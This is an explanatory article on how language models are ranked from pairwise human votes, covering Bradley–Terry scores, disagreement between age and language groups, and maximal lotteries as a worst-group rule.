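# Worst-group win-rate guarantees when ranking language models from human preferences, and what they cost on average

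## From pairwise votes to a ranking of language models

Leaderboards for language models are commonly based on votes. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a statistical procedure turns many thousands of these choices into a single ranking. Because the procedure pools all the votes, a model can rank first overall and still lose heavily in one group of voters, such as people who write their prompts in Spanish. A worst-group win-rate guarantee is a lower bound on how often the chosen model, or mix of models, wins in the group where it does worst. Raising that bound can reduce the win rate among voters as a whole. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that chooses models by such a bound, and the rule is of interest largely because of how much it reduces the overall win rate.

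### How Arena collects votes

Arena runs the best-known leaderboard of this kind. The website started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a UC Berkeley research project, and was later called LMArena until January 2026. In its main mode, a visitor types any prompt and gets side-by-side answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor can keep chatting before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count toward the ranking.

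The platform picks the two models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the site in *Chatbot Arena*, showed closely matched pairs more often, since those take more votes to tell apart. They then weighted the votes so that every pair of models counts equally in the ranking, however often visitors saw it.

Researchers working with the same votes have treated ties differently. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of about 140,000 votes, lists the four possible results without assigning them numbers. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model and discards "both bad" votes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* also counts a tie as half a point but scores "both bad" as zero. The formula Khalaf and colleagues use includes only wins and losses. If a model wins 50 comparisons,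 ties 20 and loses 30, it scores 60% with ties counted as half wins and 62.5% with ties left out. For any one pair of models, leaving ties out widens a lead but cannot reverse it. The definitions that follow count a tie as half a win.

### Win rates, margins and the margin matrix

A model's win rate against an opponent is the share of their comparisons that it wins. Its margin is the share of votes for it minus the share for the opponent. If model $i$ beat model $j$ in $w_{ij}$ of $n_{ij}$ comparisons and lost $w_{ji}$, then

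$$M_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} - w_{ji}}{n_{ij}}, \qquad \text{win rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{M_{ij}}{2}.$$

A margin of 0 is an even split, and a margin of 0.6 is a win rate of 80%. Margins are convenient because swapping the two models only flips the sign, so $M_{ji} = -M_{ij}$.

The table gives hypothetical vote counts for three models, A, B and C, from two groups of voters, one writing in English and the other in Spanish. The counts reproduce the margins of an example by Khalaf and colleagues, with three English votes for every Spanish one.

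| Comparison | English votes | Spanish votes | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 240–60 | 80–20 | 320–80 |
| B against C | 240–60 | 80–20 | 320–80 |
| A against C | 240–60 | 20–80 | 260–140 |

The last column holds the pooled votes. In it A beats B with a margin of (320 − 80)/400 = 0.6, B beats C by the same margin, and A beats C with a margin of (260 − 140)/400 = 0.3. Arranged with one row and one column per model, these numbers form the margin matrix:

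| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **B** | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **C** | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 |

Row A has no negative entry, so A beats every other model head to head in the pooled votes. Such a model is called a Condorcet winner. But C won four in five of the Spanish votes between A and C.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A matrix for fifty models has 1,225 separate margins, too many to read as a ranking. Arena condenses them with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each language model one score $\theta$ and predicts every win rate from the difference of two scores:

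$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes as probable as possible. Only differences matter, since adding ten to every score changes no prediction. LMArena therefore pins one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and places the others relative to it. The published scores also use a stretched scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

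$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_i - s_j)/400}}.$$

For the pooled votes in the example, the best fit puts A about 115 points above B and B about 115 above C. The predicted win rate of A against B is then $1/(1 + 10^{-115/400})$, or 66%. Gaps at the top of the real leaderboard are smaller. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, found that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points.

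In the example, the fit gets the order right but the win rates wrong. It predicts 66% for A against B and for B against C, compared with 80% in the votes, and 79% for A against C, compared with 65% in the votes. Score gaps add up, and B scores between A and C, so the gap between A and C has to be the largest of the three. The fit therefore predicts the most lopsided result for A against C, which is the closest contest in the data.

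The fit does preserve each model's mean win rate. At the best-fitting scores, each model's predicted win rates against its opponents add up to the same total as its observed ones. For A, 66% + 79% and 80% + 65% both come to 145%. A model with a higher score always has a higher total, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by mean win rate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove this for answers to a single prompt, assuming that the win rate of every pair is known, and trace the equality of totals back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The same algebra applies to language models when every pair counts equally. A Bradley–Terry ranking then orders models by mean win rate against a randomly drawn opponent, which voting theorists call the Borda rule.

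### What a single score cannot express

The Spanish votes in the example form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 80 to 20. No scores can reproduce this, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Each model wins one matchup and loses the other by the same margin, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, as if Spanish-speaking voters had no preferences.

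Bradley–Terry can fail even without cycles, which are the extreme case. As Lee and Chen (2025) point out in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, it assumes a single order in which every competitor does better against a lower-placed opponent than against a higher-placed one. In their best predictive model of professional matches of the computer game *StarCraft II*, more than 70% of player triplets broke that assumption. Such patterns are to be expected in games with several strategies that counter one another, and the figure should not be applied to language models. But the pooled votes above also break the assumption, without containing a cycle, because A does worse against C than against B even though B beats C.

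Pooling votes also hides opposite preferences. If half the voters prefer A to C by 80 to 20 and the other half prefer C to A by the same proportion, the pooled win rate is 50% and the two models get equal scores, as they would if every voter were indifferent. When one group is larger, the pooled result leans toward its preference. In the example, A's pooled win rate of 65% combines 80% in English with 20% in Spanish. This information is lost when the votes are pooled, before any scoring, so a better scoring formula applied to the same pooled votes would not recover it. How much real groups of voters disagree has to be measured.

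A model that beats every other model may not rank first, either. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so blue is the Condorcet winner. But red beats green by five votes to zero, so red's mean win rate is 70%, the average of 100% and 40%. Blue's is 60%, so red ranks first. Fitted to these votes, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that red beats blue about 58% of the time, but red actually gets 40% of the votes against blue. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that methods that train a language model on fitted Bradley–Terry scores can miss a Condorcet winner.

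The *Jackpot!* paper calls this outcome counterintuitive, but it can be defended. No voter ranks red last, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over a narrower majority, and some people will want a leaderboard to do that. However, red wins only because green is included. All five voters rank green directly below red, so green is in effect a slightly worse version of red. Without green, the same voters with the same opinions put blue first by three to two. A developer could therefore raise its main model's rank by entering an inferior variant, and developers release variants all the time.

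Near-copies can help even when all voters share the same taste. Hays and colleagues study this case, in which the Bradley–Terry model is correct and only the number of votes is limited. Arena typically has tens to hundreds of votes for each pair of models, so chance moves a model up or down by a few places. A second copy gets its own votes and so another chance to rank high. They prove that under fairly mild conditions this gain outweighs the extra competition from the copy, and in simulations calibrated to Arena's data, some models improved their rank substantially with one or a few copies. They also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers entered identical copies of a model on Arena and one finished several places above the other, though the confidence intervals overlapped. More votes would shrink this second effect but would not change the result in the red and green example,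 where the win rates are already exact.

### Two meanings of "average win rate"

The cost of a worst-group guarantee "on average" can mean either of two quantities, which are easy to confuse because both describe pooled votes.

One is the mean win rate over all opponents, which decides a Bradley–Terry ranking. In the example with A, B and C, it is 72.5% for A, 50% for B and 27.5% for C. The mean depends on what else is on the list. Adding green raised red's mean from 40% to 70%, although no voter changed their preference between red and blue.

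The other is the guaranteed win rate, the lowest win rate that a model gets against any single opponent. It averages over voters but not over opponents. Red's guaranteed win rate is 40%, with or without green, because blue is its hardest opponent either way. By convention, a model also counts as one of its own opponents and wins half the time against itself, so nothing can guarantee more than 50%. Blue beats both rivals with 60%, so its guaranteed win rate is exactly 50%. A also guarantees 50% on the pooled votes of the three-model example, while B and C guarantee only 20%. Among the Spanish votes, where the three models form a cycle, no single model guarantees more than 20%, but a random choice among the three does better.

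The two can rank the same candidates differently, as red and blue do. Khalaf and colleagues build their rule on the guaranteed win rate, so 50% is the best possible pooled figure in their framework. A fall from 50% to 47% means some opponent now beats the chosen models by 53 to 47 among voters overall, but it doesn't measure how they fare against other opponents.

Khalaf and colleagues also describe a "robustness–accuracy trade-off" when they compare win rates in the worst-served groups with win rates elsewhere. "Accuracy" here means the overall win rate, the share of comparisons that voters as a whole award to the chosen models. In much of machine learning, it means the share of answers that are correct. Voters can prefer a fluent answer with a mistake to a clumsy one without, so when "accuracy" falls, the chosen models win fewer votes, but their answers may be no less correct.

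## How much groups of annotators disagree, and what pooling hides

When votes are pooled, a large group can decide the result almost alone. In the three-model example, A takes 80% of the English votes against C and 20% of the Spanish ones. With weights of 70% for English and 30% for Spanish,

$$\text{pooled win rate of A} = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

A could win overall with much less support from English-speaking voters. If 20% of Spanish-speaking voters chose A, 63% of English-speaking voters would be enough for a pooled majority. If every Spanish-speaking voter chose C, A would still win overall with more than 71.4% of English-speaking voters.

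These weights are realistic. English accounts for 26,172 (71%) of the 37,109 Arena votes that Khalaf and colleagues analyse, and Polish is next with 13%. If every Polish vote went to C, A would need only 57.5% of the remaining votes to win.

When preferences are this opposed, choosing either A or C serves one group badly. But groups can also differ only in how strongly they prefer the same model. Suppose A beats C with 75% of the English votes and 55% of the Spanish ones. Both groups prefer A, so protecting the smaller group would not change the choice. A worst-group rule matters when groups favour opposite models, and more so when the margins are wide. Evidence of disagreement therefore has to show the direction and size of each group's preference, and rest on enough votes to rule out chance. Researchers have looked for such disagreement by age, ethnicity and politics in a recruited sample,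 and by language in Arena's public votes.

### Age, ethnicity and politics in a recruited sample

Arena's public voting data includes the language of each prompt but not the voter's age, ethnicity or identity. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited people whose characteristics they knew. They work at Prolific, a company that finds paid research participants, and their project, HUMAINE, covers 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom and 28 language models, most of them current in mid-2025.

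Each participant picked a topic and, for at least three turns, sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once, which kept the two conversations comparable. The participant then chose a winner or a tie on each of four qualities, such as communication style, and overall.

The sample has 22 overlapping strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so minorities get about as much data as majorities, which is an advantage over Arena. But 28 models form 378 pairs, so each stratum averages five to seven comparisons per pair, too few to estimate the margin between any two models reliably.

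Petrova and colleagues deal with this by fitting one statistical model to all the comparisons together. It extends Bradley–Terry with ties and with adjustments for demographic groups. For a given participant, the advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_i - u_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's general score and $u_i$ is the sum of its adjustments for the participant's age band, ethnic group and political group. The probabilities of a win for $i$, a tie and a win for $j$ are then in the proportion $e^{\eta} : \nu : e^{-\eta}$, and a larger $\nu$ means more ties.

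The fit uses partial pooling, which shrinks the adjustments toward zero unless the data show a consistent pattern. It shrinks the adjustments for a characteristic less when the data vary more along it, so a strong pattern by age leaves larger age adjustments. A 25-year-old Democrat's votes affect the adjustments for both age and politics, and the votes of older Democrats and young Republicans help separate the two.

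For the overall ranking, the researchers weight the adjustments by each group's share in the census. This corrects for who signed up, but the result is still an average, in which a group that makes up a tenth of the population gets only a tenth of the weight.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement as the average absolute difference between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank. This difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups.

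Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, for example, ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved the other way and ranked first in the older groups in both countries. In the US, the fitted scores therefore reverse the order of the two models between young and older adults, which is the kind of disagreement a worst-group rule is meant for.

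The size of the change is unclear because ranks are a poor guide to win rates. When models score close together, a small change in preference moves a model several places. In the Arena ranking that Moondra and colleagues fitted, the third-ranked model leads the eighth by 13 points, which on the usual scale is a predicted win rate of 52%. Petrova and colleagues say that many of the lower-ranked models in HUMAINE are statistically indistinguishable, so some of the 2.8-place change probably comes from nearly tied models switching order.

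Because the averages use absolute shifts in rank, random error would make each one positive even if all groups had identical tastes, and the paper gives no intervals for them. Comparing the three averages is more informative than looking at any one alone. The average shift by age is about twice the shift by ethnicity or politics, and it remains under a method that pulls weak patterns toward zero. All the strata have similar numbers of comparisons, so random error alone should not make the shift larger for age, and age groups in this sample very likely differ in which models they prefer.

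The case for ethnicity and politics is weaker. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a company post about an earlier round with 27 models, also found the most disagreement by age, but it put ethnicity ahead of politics, while the paper put politics ahead. The paper has only about 2,600 more comparisons than the post, so it does not independently replicate the age result. The swap suggests that the order of the two smaller effects means little. According to the post, the demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking.

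The overall tie rate rose from 9.7% among participants aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. Each age band has at least 3,696 comparisons across the two countries, so the gap is nearly four standard errors if the comparisons are independent, and it is unlikely to be chance. But it hardly affects win rates. If a model gets 60% of the decisive votes in both bands, its win rate with ties counted as half wins is 59.0% in the younger band and 58.8% in the older one.

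Participants chose their own topics, so the age difference may come from what people ask about as well as from what they like in an answer. For example, if younger people ask for more creative writing, they may favour a model that writes well, and older people with the same requests might too. The distinction is important for a developer who wants to know why a model does badly with a group. It matters less for a worst-group guarantee, since the group gets worse answers to its own questions either way.

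Adding up separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics could also miss preferences specific to a combination, such as those of older Hispanic voters. Petrova and colleagues checked for this in tie rates, but not in which model people chose. Combinations of two characteristics accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation in tie rates, depending on the country and the pair. The largest deviation, 8.5 percentage points, was in the UK for politics combined with ethnicity. Some of those combinations have very little data, such as the 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. With all three characteristics combined, nearly half the groups have fewer than 100 observations. HUMAINE can support statements about age bands, but not about most of the narrower groups within them.

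The choice of voters and setting may matter more than any of these characteristics. In HUMAINE, Magistral Medium and xAI's Grok 4 are among several models just below the top two, with closely overlapping intervals. In Moondra and colleagues' ranking from Arena votes, Grok 4 comes third of 52 models and the same version of Magistral comes last. Petrova and colleagues report no shift this large between age groups. The two platforms differ in voters, topics, conversation length and perhaps model settings, and the data do not separate these causes. But a guarantee for the worst-served group covers only groups that appear in the votes, and these two sets of voters, neither of which appears in the other's data, disagree sharply about Magistral.

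The ranks themselves are a snapshot. According to Prolific's *Product Updates*, the project later reached nearly 27,000 evaluators and 29 models.

### Do cancelled votes show disagreement?

Arena's votes cover many more languages than HUMAINE's, and Moondra and colleagues argue that language is the main source of disagreement in the Arena votes. They used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. In the body of the paper, they report that 72.28% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same two models went the other way. In the abstract, they give this share as "nearly two-thirds".

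Votes cancel at this rate even when no group disagrees with any other. Suppose that every voter has the same taste, and that this taste favours A over B on 60% of prompts. Out of 100 votes, 60 go to A and 40 to B. The 40 votes for B cancel 40 of the votes for A, so 80 of the 100 votes cancel. In general, the cancelled share for a pair of models is

$$1 - |M_{ij}|,$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the margin. The figure is the margin in another form, and it measures how close contests are. A cancelled share of 72% corresponds to an average contest of about 64 to 36. Arena's preference for closely matched pairs pushes the share up further.

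The same objection applies to a second figure. The global ranking gives the eventual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about one vote in ten. Moondra and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking is a compromise between conflicting groups, although they acknowledge that Arena's choice of pairs explains part of it. But if voters choose one model 60% of the time, the correct forecast is 60%, whether each voter has the same 60% chance of choosing it or the voters belong to two camps with fixed and opposite preferences. The public data can't be used to distinguish these cases because they don't show which votes came from the same person, which the paper lists as a limitation.

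Moondra and colleagues also call the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable. On Arena's website in May 2026, the first model led the fiftieth by 50 points, which they translate into a 53% chance of winning. On Arena's usual scale, a 50-point lead means a win probability of about 57%.

The paper describes that same scale, but its conversion table uses powers of $e$ instead of powers of 10, which gives 53%. Using powers of 10 more than doubles the margin, from 0.06 to 0.14, though 57% is still a modest lead. The paper's own ranking from the 2025 votes is much less flat. Ranks 1 and 50 are 268 points apart, which predicts a win rate of 82% with powers of 10 and 66% even with powers of $e$. So we can infer little from the flat top of the live website about the votes used to study disagreement.

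### Score spreads within languages

For more direct evidence, Moondra and colleagues split the votes into groups by language, language family, type of task, and combinations of language or family with task. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each group with at least 50 votes, which gave 388 rankings, and measured each ranking's spread, the distance between its highest and lowest scores. Compared with the global ranking, the spread within languages was about a hundred times as large, and the group rankings gave much higher probabilities to the winners of their own groups' votes. They conclude that voters within a language agree with one another and that the global ranking hides conflicts between groups whose own views are consistent.

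Small groups produce wide spreads by chance. Fifty votes on 52 models give each model about two comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about 13 would win both of their comparisons by luck and about 13 would lose both. Bradley–Terry has no finite best score for a model that never loses, because raising its score always improves the fit. The published score then depends on when the software stops. Fifty comparisons also cannot link all 52 models, because that takes at least 51. The difference in scores is arbitrary between models that no chain of comparisons links. In an example from Moondra and colleagues on Italian creative writing, the fit ranks four models from first to last, although no comparison links one pair to the other.

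The size of the reported spread also suggests a fit with no finite best score. The global ranking runs from 1,144 down to 867, a spread of 277 points. A hundred times that is about 28,000 points, or odds of $10^{69}$ to one on the usual scale. No group of voters prefers one language model to another that consistently, and a few dozen votes could not show it if one did.

Testing each ranking on the same votes it was fitted to makes the problem worse. A ranking with dozens of adjustable scores can match a few dozen votes almost perfectly, even if the voters chose at random, so a close match is no evidence that the ranking can predict the same group's next vote. A fair test would fit the ranking to some of a language's votes and predict the rest. The small portfolios of rankings that Moondra and colleagues build from these fits have the same weakness.

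The paper also reports rankings fitted to random groups of votes and to groups defined by the hour, and the spreads were much narrower than across language groups. If the random groups were as small as the language groups, this would be strong evidence that chance alone doesn't explain the wider spread across languages, since chance would affect both equally. But the paper does not state the size of either kind of group.

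The narrow spreads across hourly groups suggest that each group is one of the 24 hours of the day, with about 4,500 votes on average, some ninety times the minimum for a language. If the groups were single hours of a collection period that lasted about a hundred days, they would average about 45 votes, and groups that small would show extreme scores whatever their voters thought. Rankings by type of task also had narrow spreads, and with only ten task categories those groups must be large too. The wide spreads appear in divisions that produce many small groups, and the narrow ones in divisions that produce a few large groups. Either a real effect of language or group size alone could produce this pattern.

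Shuffling the language labels among the votes while keeping the group sizes the same would distinguish between the two explanations. If the spread shrank, the difference would be due to language.

They also partly checked whether pooling favours large languages. For each language with at least 100 votes, they computed how often the global ranking gave the winner a probability of at least 55%. If the ranking mainly reflected the views of people who speak the largest languages, it should do better on their votes. The fitted line is almost flat, with a slope of −0.003. This is weak evidence, since English is a single point among many, but it gives no sign that speakers of smaller languages fare systematically worse under the global ranking.

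The shifts in rank are harder to dismiss completely. The global top five move by 5 to 14 places on average across language families, and Grok 4 drops to last place in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. Some of those families have few votes, so a last place there could be due to chance. This is less of a concern for the Slavic family, because Polish and Russian alone supply more than 8,000 votes in the smaller set of models that Khalaf and colleagues use. Moondra and colleagues find that rankings fitted to Slavic and Germanic languages account for different shares of the votes, but they don't report how often voters in the two families favour opposite models, or by how much.

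### What the reversal rates measure

Khalaf and colleagues kept 23 models and the four most common prompt languages (English, Polish, Russian and Chinese) from the same release of Arena votes. For each pair of models, they calculated the probability that two languages, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, favour opposite models. This reversal rate is between 42% and 47% in the five pairs with the most disagreement.

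The highest rate, 0.467, belongs to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The majority favoured Gemini in Chinese (5 votes), Polish (17) and Russian (10), and Opus in English (54). That makes 32 votes from languages on Gemini's side and 54 on the other, out of 86. The published figure follows from these counts alone:

$$2 \times \frac{32}{86} \times \frac{54}{86} \approx 0.467.$$

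The factor of two accounts for the languages being drawn in either order. The same calculation reproduces the other four published rates. It allows both draws to select the same language, although the paper's formula requires two different ones. Under that requirement, the rate for this pair would be 85%.

The 32 votes are all the votes cast in the three languages, including those for Opus, so the rate does not depend on how strongly each group preferred either model. It would be the same whether 51% of Polish voters favoured Gemini or all of them did. Khalaf and colleagues write that the non-English groups prefer Gemini substantially more, but their list of pairs gives only directions and vote counts, not margins.

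The rates also depend largely on how many people write in English. When the languages split into two camps, the published calculation gives at most 50%, which it reaches when each camp has half the votes. In four of the five pairs, English disagrees with the other three languages. English accounts for 71% of all votes, so any such pair with a typical language mix has a rate of about 42%. A rate near 47% means that English had a smaller share of the votes on that pair, not that the disagreement was deeper.

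The preferred model in each group is uncertain. The Chinese-language majority for Gemini comes from a sample of five votes. If 60% of Chinese-language voters actually preferred Opus, a sample that size would still show a majority for Gemini 32% of the time. If the Chinese-language majority were for Opus instead, the rate for the pair would fall from 47% to 43%.

Khalaf and colleagues also picked these five pairs as the most extreme of 253. When two models are evenly matched, each language's majority is close to a coin toss, so English disagrees with all three other languages about one time in eight. If about 40 of the 253 pairs were that evenly matched, chance would be enough to produce five such pairs. The list could therefore have come about whether or not there are real differences between languages.

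### How many votes it takes to see a disagreement

The same vote counts show how precisely these data can measure a group's preference between two models. The table divides each language's votes equally among the 253 pairs and gives the 95% margin of error for a win rate near 50%, assuming independent votes.

| Prompt language | Votes | Share of votes | Average votes per pair | Margin of error for one pair |
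|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26,172 | 71% | 103 | ±10 points |
| Polish | 4,842 | 13% | 19 | ±22 points |
| Russian | 3,530 | 10% | 14 | ±26 points |
| Chinese | 2,565 | 7% | 10 | ±31 points |

For a typical pair, the English and Polish win rates have to differ by about 24 points to be distinguishable from chance. The 60-point gap between English and Spanish voters in the three-model example would be easy to detect, but a gap between 55% and 45% would be too small, even though the two groups of voters would favour opposite models. If all 253 pairs were tested at the usual 5% threshold, about 13 would look different by chance alone.

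Although the results for single pairs are uncertain, a test that combines all the pairs could use all 4,842 Polish votes at once and might well show that Polish and English voters differ. It would not show which pairs they differ on. Similarly, in a single HUMAINE age band in each country, each model appears in at least 130 comparisons on average, which is enough to estimate roughly how well it does in that band overall. But each pair of models has only five to seven comparisons, far too few to estimate a model's margin against a particular rival.

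The best-supported disagreement is therefore between age groups in the US and the UK. The participants' ages were known, the strata were similar in size, and the disagreement is about twice as large as the differences by ethnicity or politics, which may be partly noise. HUMAINE's published figures show that age groups rank models differently, but not how many percentage points of win rate an age group loses when the overall favourite is chosen for it. Differences by language are plausible, since a model can be fluent in English and clumsy in Polish, but the cancelled votes, score spreads and reversal rates do not establish how large they are.

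## Maximal lotteries: a mix of models that no opponent beats on pooled votes

Khalaf and colleagues adapted their worst-group rule from the maximal lottery, an older voting rule that uses only pooled votes. A lottery is a probability distribution over models, such as A with probability 70% and B with 30%. Its win rate against an opponent is the average of its models' win rates, weighted by probability. Among the Spanish votes in the three-model example, a lottery can do better than any single model, because each opponent that beats one of the three loses to another.

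### The margin matrix as a game

The two groups in the example have these margin matrices, with rows and columns in the order A, B, C:

$$M^{\text{EN}} = 0.6 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{ES}} = 0.6 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose two players play a game on such a matrix. The first picks a lottery $p$. The second sees it and picks an opponent $q$, which can be one model or another lottery. The first player then receives the expected margin

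$$p^\top M q = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, M_{ij}\, q_j,$$

and the second player loses the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum. A maximal lottery is a best choice for the first player when the second always picks the hardest opponent. It is a lottery $p$ that attains

$$\max_p \, \min_q \; p^\top M q.$$

The second player gains nothing by mixing. A lottery's margin against a mix is an average of its margins against the models in the mix, so one of those models is at least as hard to beat as the mix. The lottery's guaranteed win rate is therefore its lowest win rate against any single model.

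The value of this game is 0 for every margin matrix. It cannot be higher, because the second player can always copy $p$. In $p^\top M p$, the term for A against B cancels the term for B against A, and so on for every pair, so the total is 0. To see that the value cannot be lower, we need the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It implies that the order of moves makes no difference when both players can mix:

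$$\max_p \min_q \, p^\top M q = \min_q \max_p \, p^\top M q.$$

On the right-hand side, the first player moves second and can copy $q$ to get a margin of at least 0, which is a win rate of at least 50%. Some lottery therefore guarantees a 50% win rate whatever the votes are, and no lottery guarantees more.

For the English votes, that lottery is A alone. For the Spanish votes, the margins of $p$ against A, B and C are

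$$0.6\,(p_C - p_B), \qquad 0.6\,(p_A - p_C), \qquad 0.6\,(p_B - p_A).$$

None of the three can be negative, so $p_C \ge p_B \ge p_A \ge p_C$, and each model gets probability one third. Against any opponent, the mix wins 20%, 50% or 80% of the time, depending on which model is drawn, and 50% on average. Any single model is guaranteed only 20%.

When the margins in a three-model cycle are unequal, each model's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. If C beat A by only 0.12 (56 to 44) and the other margins stayed at 0.6, the weights would be 5/11 for A, 1/11 for B and 5/11 for C. With more models, we can find the weights by linear programming, a standard and fast method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Halpern and colleagues note that the solution is unique for almost every margin matrix, with exceptions when margins tie.

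### Kreweras, Fishburn and a uniqueness theorem

Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) notes that this first version used only the direction of each majority, not its size. Any cycle of three models therefore gives each model a third of the probability, whether they win by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, arrived at the rule independently and described the result as a lottery "socially as preferred as every other lottery". Fishburn's definition covers both the version with margins and the version with directions only. Over the next three decades, economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists each rediscovered the rule or a variant of it. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method, applies the same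 max-min objective to a language model's choice of answers.

The strongest theoretical argument for the rule comes from Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, which the journal *Econometrica* published in 2016. They start from two requirements:

- **Population-consistency.** If two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the two groups together should choose it too.
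- **Composition-consistency.** If every voter ranks some alternatives next to each other, with nothing else in between, those alternatives count as variants of one another. Adding a variant should not change the weight of anything outside the family. Within the family, the rule should divide the weight as it would if the family stood alone.

They prove that, under some mild background conditions, no rule that chooses winners without assigning probabilities meets both requirements. Among rules that may return lotteries, only the maximal lottery does. Brandl and Brandt later adapted the proof from fractions of a population to a finite number of voters. They also showed that the theorem needs an unlimited supply of possible alternatives, since other rules meet both requirements when the supply is finite.

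The maximal lottery also gives all the weight to a Condorcet winner when there is one. If A beats every other model, any lottery with some weight on B or C has a negative margin against A, so it cannot guarantee 50%. The Borda rule, which ranks by mean win rate, meets population-consistency but can rank another model above a Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues present their theorem as one way to settle the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, which dates from the 18th century.

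How a ranking method treats variants matters most on a leaderboard where developers enter many versions of a model. In the earlier three-colour example, where adding green lifted red above blue, the maximal lottery gives blue all the weight with or without green. In the uneven cycle above, an exact copy of A would share A's 5/11, and B and C would keep their weights. A copy that 51% of voters find slightly worse than A would get no weight, because A would take all the weight in a lottery between the two alone.

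These guarantees apply to the margins in the matrix, but a real leaderboard can only estimate those margins, so submitting a second copy of a model would still give a developer another chance at a lucky result. Missing votes also cause a problem, because Khalaf and colleagues enter a margin of 0 for any pair without votes. A new model that had won its only comparison, against a weak opponent, would then have no negative margin and would be a maximal lottery by itself. A leaderboard that used the rule would have to exclude models until they had been compared with most of their rivals.

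### What the weights mean on a leaderboard

A company can use a lottery by drawing a model at random for each request. Brandl and colleagues point out that the weights can also be shares of time or money, so the company could instead send a third of its traffic to each of three models. They expect people to accept chance more readily in frequent, small decisions than in a presidential election, and a service that answers thousands of requests a day clearly makes frequent decisions. The 50% is still an average over draws. In the Spanish cycle, a third of the draws select the model that loses to the chosen opponent by 80 to 20.

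A maximal lottery often puts all its weight on one alternative, as it does whenever there is a Condorcet winner. In simulated elections that Brandl and colleagues cite, with 15 voters and a standard model of political opinion, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with fifty. With up to 30 alternatives, fewer than four received any weight on average. Votes on language models may behave differently, but on the Arena votes that Khalaf and colleagues analyse, the maximal lottery gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 100% of the weight. They call the models that can receive weight the "bipartisan set" and suggest reading it as a top tier. Here that tier has one member, and the lottery doesn't rank the other models.

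*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) obtains a full ranking by computing maximal lotteries repeatedly. Every model with positive probability in the first lottery goes on the top level. Those models are then removed, and a new lottery determines the next level, until no models remain. A model's score is its level, counted from 0 at the bottom, plus its probability within that level. On an early release of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the method sorted 20 models into 17 levels. GPT-4 was alone at the top with a score of 17.00, and Anthropic's Claude v1 was next with 16.00. A whole number usually means that the model beat every other remaining model, but the one-point gap is the same whether it won by 51 to 49 or by 90 to 10.

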